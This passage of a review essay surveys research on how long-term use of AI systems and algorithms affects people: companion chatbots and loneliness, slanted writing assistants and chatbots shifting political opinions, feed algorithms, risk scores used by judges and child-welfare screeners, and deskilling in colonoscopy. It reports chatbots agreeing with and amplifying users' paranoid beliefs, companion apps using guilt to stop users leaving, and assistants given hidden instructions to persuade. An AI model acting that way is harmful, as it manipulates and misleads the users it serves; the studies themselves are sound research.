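| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The assigned conditions made very little difference. Even these small figures aren't simply the effects of the assignment, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent, and people spent longer with the voices (about 6 minutes a day, compared with 4 for text). If a voice affects people partly by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that part of the effect.

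News reports and later papers mostly cite the last row. People who talked longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even allowing for their starting scores. But the trial didn't assign people to heavy use, so it can't separate harm done by the chatbot from the effects of a bad month, perhaps after a breakup, which could make someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to the chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and saw other people slightly less, but there was no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

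Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Replika users who saw it as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. With fewer than 80 people per group, the trial could have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

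*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. Four weeks after the study ended, researchers asked participants whether they had kept using the companion or playing the games. This is closer to a test of dependence than most of the evidence, because nobody was paying them to continue. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and someone who installs Replika because she is lonely might find it harder to stop. The review also describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or fear of missing out, which kept people talking longer.

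### Long conversations and vulnerable people

The trials mostly describe ordinary adults using a chatbot for minutes a day. The most alarming reports are about people who talked with one for hours or days and harmed themselves or came to believe that they were being persecuted. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation called bidirectional belief amplification. (In a folie à deux, two people share and reinforce a delusion.) A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot treats it as plausible because it tends to agree and adapts to what is already in the conversation. The user takes this as outside confirmation and states the suspicion more strongly, and the stronger statement shapes the chatbot's next answer.

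The effect of an assistant's bias toward agreement is expected to be worst in people who draw firm conclusions from little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and in people with few friends to contradict them. People with social anxiety may also prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so lose contact with people who would have challenged their beliefs.

Their own test simulated 300 conversations without human participants. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, another played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Higher paranoia in the employee's message predicted higher paranoia in the chatbot's reply (a coefficient of 0.45), which in turn predicted higher paranoia in the employee's next message (0.37).

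If we read the coefficients as points on the scale, one extra point in the employee's message adds 0.45 points to the reply, which adds about 0.17 points to the employee's next message. The extra paranoia would therefore fade if it depended only on the exchange. It can build up only if much of the paranoia in each side's earlier messages also carries over into its later ones, as it might for a person with a fixed suspicion. The researchers also told the chatbot which manner to adopt, from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions, so the simulation shows that the loop can happen in text but doesn't show how often it does.

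The remaining evidence comes from press reports and from patients whom two of the authors have seen in British clinics. Such cases can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since people often become more isolated and talk more about their suspicions as a psychosis develops. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary published in November, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) likewise write that nobody has established a direct causal link between chatbots and the reported deaths. They also cite OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a rare effect could harm many people in a group that large, though the figure doesn't mean that the chatbot caused their distress.

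Chatbots may help some of the same people. Users have reported feeling happier, getting advice without judgement and having fewer suicidal thoughts. Hopkins and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of randomized trials suggesting that chatbots built for therapy can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. General-purpose assistants have not had the same testing, and a person in distress may not know or care which kind she is using. Users also don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons, but a fluent assistant can usually supply good-sounding reasons for what its user already believes.

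Dohnány and colleagues suggest a public system for reporting harm from chatbots, modelled on Britain's "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. It could reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. To learn how common these harms are, researchers would also need to know how many similar people had long conversations without being harmed, and companies hold most of those records.

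## How slanted assistants and feeds move opinions and choices

A sycophantic assistant reinforces the view each user already holds. An assistant can also push all its users toward the same view, for example by always suggesting arguments for one side of a debate. Because such a debate may have no right answer, researchers can't measure this influence by counting users' errors. Instead, they randomly assign people to assistants that lean in different directions, or to no assistant, and compare their opinions at the end. A difference between the groups shows that the assistants influenced opinions, but not which group is mistaken.

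### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could press tab to accept. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

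People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for its side. This was partly for convenience, since the effect was larger among people who finished quickly. But on average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without taking any suggested words. Their opinions moved too. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction, about 0.2 standard deviations in each case.

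Few people noticed the slant. Thirty percent of those who disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with only 10 percent of those who agreed with it.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, so they couldn't measure how far any one person had moved. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later did ask beforehand, in the second of two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments, which included 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

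About 30 percent of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions also shifted. In the GPT-3 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none tended to disagree with the assistant from the start, which makes their shift more striking.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while those of people who wrote without it did not. Again, most users thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. Both experiments measured only short-term effects.

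### Talking with a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Republicans and Democrats talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that had a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or neither. In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, then could revise it after getting the chatbot's feedback. On average, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5, while Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

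In the other task, people asked the chatbot about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative one reduced support for the topics that liberals tend to favour. The liberal one did not increase that support, apparently because the neutral chatbot had already moved supporters of both parties in that direction. This supposedly neutral chatbot had declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the questions in a political test. An assistant can therefore influence opinions without stating any, and comparing a slanted assistant with a "neutral" one may not reveal the full effect of either.

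Of the people given a slanted chatbot, 54 percent recognized that it was biased, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and Fisher and colleagues couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias. Some people might have noticed it because their chatbot pushed them especially hard.

### Warnings work better in conversation

Experiments that randomly assign warnings about an assistant's bias have found different results for writing and conversation. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether they were told before they wrote or immediately afterwards.

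A brief warning was much more successful in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's political views. Warning people that such systems can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change by about half.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a smaller effect among 2,144 people. GPT-4.1 argued against an economic misconception each person held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The strongest warning said that the model's training data favoured the opposing party and showed a picture of OpenAI's head with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28 percent. People who saw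 it wrote and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

In this experiment the chatbot was defending the consensus among academic economists, so the warning helped people keep a belief that was probably wrong.

### How much is left weeks later

Several teams have measured how much of a single conversation's effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that 5 to 10 months after a conversation, its effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

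Changes in other attitudes fade at different rates. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans think, but most of the effect was gone within a week. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested chatbots that favoured either following moral rules or producing the best outcomes. Both chatbots' effects were still present two weeks later, although the effect of the one that favoured rules had weakened. Each chatbot's group had only about 60 people.

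Changes in opinion don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, only $0.4^{10}$, or about a hundredth of one percent, would be left after ten months. The long follow-up found about 14 percent left after a median of ten months. Perhaps most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts, though the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

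### Does repeated exposure add up?

If part of each shift remains at the next exposure, the shifts should accumulate and then level off, like the loss of trust from a permanent pump fault in Lee and Moray's equation. If 40 percent of a shift remains after a month, monthly conversations would eventually have $1/(1-0.4)$, or about 1.7, times the effect of one conversation, and weekly ones almost 5 times. These estimates assume that the effect fades steadily and that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. The second assumption is doubtful because the user will have heard the arguments before.

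Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, tested repetition within a single session. They showed 1,488 undecided American voters slanted content about two candidates on imitations of Google, Twitter and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. If $p$ people favoured a candidate before seeing content slanted toward that candidate and $p'$ did afterwards, the measure of influence is

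$\frac{p' - p}{p} \times 100$

So if 50 people out of 100 favour a candidate at first, a value of 22.6 means that about 61 do at the end.

| | Search results | Tweets | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one exposure | 14.3 | 49.7 | 72.1 |
| After two | 20.2 | 61.8 | 91.2 |
| After three | 22.6 | 69.1 | 98.6 |

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from the same research group, calls the combined impact of these exposures additive. That is true only in the sense that the total kept rising, as the second search added 5.9 points and the third only 2.4. Each search also showed participants new web pages, so they got more information as well as more of the same slant. Most participants didn't seem to notice the slant, though about 26 percent did in the search experiment. The tweets may have had unusually large effects because they were about two Australian politicians whom participants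 knew almost nothing about.

A much longer experiment found almost no accumulation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

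Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the hidden effect was growing.

Basic income rarely came up. Partway through, Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the people with the slanted version still never saw it mentioned. The experiment is therefore a good test of how much persuasion a chatbot can slip into ordinary use, but not of frequent exposure. The researchers did compare people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings with people whose conversations suggested few. Those with many averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the others, but the effect on them was no larger.

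The platform could change people's opinions when they had to discuss a subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave both sides. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

Users also noticed the hidden persuasion a little, rating the slanted version 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose assistant argued harder would probably lose more users. However, a general left-wing or right-wing slant could appear in far more conversations than arguments about one policy. Velez and colleagues acknowledge this but expect outside audits to find such a slant more easily.

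### When a feed changes what people see next

A feed can have a lasting influence by changing which sources people choose. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks. One feed showed posts from accounts the user followed in chronological order, while the other used an algorithm to select and rank posts, including some from other accounts. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news media.

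Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. It did not significantly change their party loyalty or their feelings about the two parties. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views, even though about three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed.

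The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later turned the algorithm off would still see those accounts in their feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views. This may be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found none.

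But Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect persists by comparing two groups in the X experiment who had already chosen different feeds or stayed with the default, and who may have differed in how easily they could be influenced. A direct test would move people onto the algorithm and then turn it off for them, which the experiment did not do.

### An AI that always predicts the same choice

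An AI might influence a choice without arguing for an option or even recommending one. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The contents are fixed before she chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But if she thinks the AI can foresee her choice, she may take only Box B because she expects it to be empty if she takes both.

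In a single round, 42 to 45 percent of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15.3 percent when a random generator had filled Box B. In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and their winnings after each. There was no real AI. The prediction was always "only Box B" for 100 people and always "both" for the other 101.

When the prediction was always "only Box B", the share who left Box A stayed about the same. When it was always "both", the share fell but was still 30.6 percent in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3 percent from the random generator and conclude that the AI's influence persisted despite repeated failures.

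A simpler explanation for much of this is how much people won. When the prediction was always "both", Box B was always empty, so people who left Box A won nothing and had a reason to change. When the prediction was always "only Box B", people who left Box A won $3 every time and had little reason to try taking both, which paid $4. The 15.3 percent figure also comes from a different experiment with only one round. A fairer comparison would be with people who played five rounds with a random generator and found the same boxes full or empty.

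The accuracy of the fixed predictions rose from 51 to 59 percent across the two groups as more people took both boxes. People were adapting to the game, though someone who saw only the accuracy figure might think the AI was learning about them. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent, so repeated play did not seem to increase their faith in it.

### Arguments, repetition or habit

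A slanted assistant may change minds by supplying arguments that people hadn't considered. People may also come to believe what they find themselves writing, grow used to a view they keep seeing, or stay with the default.

The writing experiments give some evidence that slanted assistants shift opinions by means other than argument. In the GPT-3 experiment, the slant appeared in people's first sentences and did not grow as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues would have expected a more gradual change if arguments had been convincing people. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, suggests that judging an assistant's suggestions displaces writers' own ideas, even though the writers feel in full control. This could explain why opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. Generated pictures of financial managers also changed people's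 choices without any argument.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, political conversations with a chatbot were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message, and those chatbots argued openly. The weaker effect of the list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that arguments matter less than the act of writing. Interactive text may persuade more because it responds to what a person has just said, or because people skim lists.

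Arguments matter in conversation. The always-wrong adviser persuaded far more students by discussing a question than by giving a one-line hint. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation included a median of 212 words about the policy, compared with 54 in a hidden attempt, and repeated short mentions had little effect. This suggests that repetition alone isn't a strong influence, at least in such small amounts. The search experiment can't show whether repetition alone has an effect, because it combined repetition with new information.

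These explanations may also account for the mixed results with warnings. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade her can question its arguments, as the warned participants did with GPT-4.1. But if a writing assistant influences her by occupying her attention while she forms a sentence, she has little to argue against, even if she knows it is biased. Letting her finish a draft before the suggestions appear might help more.

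## What happens over months and years at work

Most people in these experiments used an assistant for minutes or weeks, and their answers had no consequences outside the study. Judges, social workers and doctors may use the same tool for years, and their mistakes can send someone to jail or leave a cancer undetected. Several studies have followed such professionals for months or years. Few of the tools had a known bias, so these studies are better evidence on whether people keep using a tool, override its errors or lose skill than on whether they adopt its bias.

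### Judges who went back to their old habits

A 2011 law in Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when setting bail, the conditions on which a defendant can stay out of jail before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases and found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released. The changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. By early 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020).

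Something similar happened in Virginia, where judges used risk scores in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

One possible reason is that a judge will probably hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but she never finds out whether someone she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore come to seem too lenient. Judges who have to keep voters or politicians happy have a further reason to be cautious, and the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* attributes some of the resistance to risk scores to the way judges get and keep their jobs. Kentucky judges also faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

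Going back to old habits wasn't necessarily a mistake. In Kentucky, missed court dates and crimes committed before trial rose along with releases. In Virginia, there was no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept using a risk-scoring tool but resisted many of its errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect from January 2015 to December 2017. The workers decided which reports to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case if the removal score was 18 or higher.

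A glitch made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool sometimes calculated a score from an incomplete family history. Most errors were small, and they made some scores too high and others too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

The tool clearly influenced the workers, who investigated 58 percent of the highest-risk cases before its introduction and 71 percent afterwards. The increase lasted through the 17 months of data. But among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

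Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and still investigated 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake.

The workers seem to have done all this without discovering the glitch. They could read the family's records and knew what the caller had said, so they could reach a better decision without knowing how the score was wrong. This is a different skill from subtracting two kilograms from a robot's reading, and it works even when nobody has noticed the bias. The data can't show, however, whether workers doubted a score or would have made the same decision without seeing one.

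De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The screeners, by contrast, had more trouble with scores that were too high. Perhaps professionals mostly catch errors that go against their own inclinations. If so, a bias that matches a profession's inclinations could go uncorrected for years.

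People can also introduce bias by overriding a tool unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more. Stevenson found no effect of the tool on racial disparities after accounting for different trends between regions, so whether the tool widened the gap may depend partly on whether differences between counties count as its effect. In Allegheny County, the workers' willingness to follow the tool did not seem to widen racial disparities.

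### A nurse who could predict the model

A professional may also absorb a model's judgements over several years. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a case that Kwong and colleagues published in 2024. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at this Canadian children's hospital, reads ultrasounds of children whose kidneys may be obstructed. She also oversees an AI model that predicts how severe each case is. Over time she found she could anticipate its answers. The share of these children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 percent over three years.

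The model was still in a silent trial, meaning it ran on real patients but did not inform their care. Kwong and colleagues attribute the change in Rickard's judgement to her repeated exposure to the model, and call it "induced belief revision". With only one person and no comparison, it's hard to rule out that she simply got better with three more years of practice. Fewer scans are an improvement only if the children who weren't scanned didn't need a scan.

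If the explanation is right, though, experts can show the same kind of carry-over as medical students, and a biased model could pass on its errors before anyone officially uses it. Carry-over would also spoil the silent trial, which is meant to compare the model with clinicians it hasn't influenced. *The silent trial* reports that in an earlier trial of the same model, from August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the predictions and the clinical team did not see them. Rickard's team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure, especially where one person provides most of the care.

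### Finding fewer growths without the AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI on other patients.

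The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

This study was about lost skill, not a biased AI. The doctors found fewer growths when the system was off, but nobody reported that it was biased toward flagging some growths over others, or that the doctors had copied its mistakes.

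The study was observational, so other things may have changed along with the AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could also lower detection. Sampling error alone means the true decline could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. But some of those centres may have had unusually high rates by chance in the first three months, in which case their rates would have fallen anyway.

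A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

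| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other patients when they were tested without it. An earlier study found that people's eyes travel less over the screen when a system is marking polyps for them. This could explain the decline, and a habit of looking around less might disappear once the AI is gone.

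But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a substantial loss. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' true rate after AI could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent, and 23 percent would be a decline of 5 points. The AI also didn't help these doctors while it was on. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to erode their skills.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors can improve a great deal in three years, so growing experience might have hidden a loss of skill.

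### Why lost skill protects a bias

A user who has lost skill is less able to catch a biased machine's errors. Suppose an AI flags every polyp except flat ones, which make up 10 in every 100. A doctor who finds 70 percent of polyps without the AI will miss 3 in every 100 with it, all of them flat. If her own detection rate drops to 50 percent, she will miss 5. The clinic might not notice, because the combined detection rate falls only from 97 to 95 percent, but the share of flat polyps she misses rises from 30 to 50 percent.

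Her own opinion also becomes a worse check on the machine, so she would find it harder to notice that the machine had become less accurate. If she is right on 70 percent of two-option questions, a machine whose accuracy drops by 20 percentage points will agree with her 8 points less often. If her accuracy has fallen to 60 percent, the same drop will reduce agreement by only 4 points.

### Why trials can get the effect wrong

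It's hard to measure how people change with exposure to an AI, even in a randomized trial. A common method is to randomize case by case, so that a doctor sees the AI's advice for some patients and not for others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* shows that this can mislead, because a doctor who gets advice on half her cases builds up only half the exposure she would have if the hospital used the AI for everyone.

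In the paper's model of growing automation bias, the chance that a person agrees with the algorithm when she sees its advice is

$q_0 + \beta_Z + \beta_S S$

Here $q_0$ is how often she would agree without seeing the advice, and $\beta_Z$ is the immediate effect of seeing it. $S$ is a running average of her past exposure, and $\beta_S$ is how strongly that exposure affects her. In the long run, $S$ reaches 1 for someone who always gets advice and averages one half for someone who gets it on half her cases.

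Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no decisions, that it immediately raises people's agreement with it by 10 percentage points, and that full exposure adds another 20. If the hospital used the AI for everyone, people would eventually agree with it 30 points more often than if they had never had it. In the trial, they would agree only 20 points more often.

To turn agreement into accuracy, consider 100 decisions in which a person switches to the algorithm's answer. She corrects 80 errors and makes 20 new ones, for a net gain of 60. Each extra point of agreement therefore adds 0.6 points of accuracy. The true long-run benefit is 18 points, but the trial estimates 12. If $p$ is the share of cases with advice and $\mu$ is how often the algorithm is right, the general formula for the distortion is

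$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta_S$

which gives $-0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.2$, or −6 points.

The paper also models alert fatigue, in which each wrong recommendation makes people less willing to agree. Suppose agreement would fall by 50 points if all the advice were wrong. If one recommendation in five is wrong, full use lowers agreement by 10 points, which cancels the immediate effect. In the trial, people see half as many errors, so agreement falls by only 5 points and the AI still seems to help.

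In calibrated reliance, people learn to agree with the algorithm more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The table uses an assumed change in agreement of 20 points in each direction at full exposure.

| How people change | True long-run gain in accuracy | Gain estimated by the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 18 points | 12 points |
| Alert fatigue | 0 points | 3 points |
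| Calibrated reliance | 26 points | 16 points |

A hospital that relies on these numbers could buy a tool that its staff will eventually ignore, or reject one they would have learned to use well.

The results are more worrying for a biased algorithm. Growing automation bias looks beneficial in the table only because the algorithm is usually right. If the algorithm always gets one kind of case wrong, every extra point of agreement with it lowers accuracy on those cases by a point. The true long-run harm for these cases would be 30 points, but the trial would estimate 20.

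These models assume that people's unaided decisions stay the same, so they leave out lost skill, which could distort a trial further. Suppose the Polish doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies with AI, the same rate as before AI was introduced. In the same months, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies without AI. Comparing these two rates, AI would seem to add 6 percentage points, although patients would be no better off than before it was introduced.

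### A better design and its price

The paper recommends randomizing people instead of cases, in what it calls a stepped double wedge design. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, some start using it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing new users with people who have never had it measures the immediate effect, and comparing long-standing users with new ones measures the effect of habituation. Comparing people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it measures how much skill was lost or gained.

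Separating these effects can help employers decide what to do. If an algorithm makes decisions worse at first but better later, staff could practise with it before using it on real cases. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, staff might need refresher training, or to get the algorithm's advice only on the cases where it helps most.

The design needs many participants. In the paper's simulations of growing automation bias, the design estimated the overall effect more precisely than case-by-case randomization only with at least about 175 people when full exposure raised agreement by 20 points. When full exposure raised agreement by 10 points, it needed at least about 833. The median trial in the paper's review had 89 people, and the two colonoscopy studies had 19 and 13. A simpler trial that gives half the people the algorithm throughout measures the overall effect more efficiently,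 but it can't separate immediate effects from habituation or lost skill. Colleagues also influence each other, so researchers may have to randomize whole hospitals.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, and that the longer studies mostly track trust and reliance rather than whether people can still reason independently. One exception followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they used the AI's feedback.

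### How professionals differ from people in experiments

Professionals don't necessarily get better feedback than people in experiments. The child-welfare workers saw investigators' findings only for the cases they sent for investigation, and a doctor may not find out about a missed growth for years, if ever. As they gain experience, professionals can therefore become confident about a tool without learning much about what it misses.

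Professionals are accountable for their decisions, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. But accountable people may try to avoid blame instead of trying to be accurate. A judge who expects criticism only for releasing the wrong person has a reason to override low risk scores even when the scores are right.

Being free to ignore the tool helps only if people have something else to base their decisions on. Kentucky judges could disregard the scores, and the screeners could usually do so without asking anyone. The medical students who copied a faulty AI were also free to ignore it, and could see the right answer for themselves. The screeners differed because they had done the same job without the tool and had the records it had misread.

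Expertise offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3 percent of the time when it was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The experiment did not test routine work with a real product.

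Future professionals may never practise without AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced would catch its errors as well as those who had learned the job without it. Early evidence from colonoscopy is somewhat encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares the later independent work of six doctors, some trained with AI and some conventionally, and reports better quality measures for those trained with AI. But six doctors is a very small sample, and finding more growths overall doesn't show whether they would notice the ones their AI tends to miss.

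## The ethics of exposing people to a biased agent over time

A doctor who trains with an AI that misses flat growths may learn to miss them herself. Probably nobody asked whether she accepted that risk, and the patients she examines years later won't know about it. If long-term contact with a biased agent can change people in this way, someone has to decide when the exposure is acceptable, what users should be told, and who is responsible for the results.

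### Influence that users don't notice

People can consent only to what they know about. In the experiments by Glickman and Sharot, participants couldn't tell which algorithm had shifted their judgement, so they could neither agree to the shift nor resist it. This seems to violate their autonomy, even if the shift was small.

Most learning happens without the learner's agreement. Children pick up an accent and trainee doctors pick up their supervisors' habits without agreeing to either. It's also rational to learn from a source that is right more often than the learner. Suppose a novice is right in 80 percent of cases and a machine in 95 percent. If she can't tell which cases the machine gets wrong, she does best to adopt its judgement in all of them, because her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points even if she takes on some of its bias.

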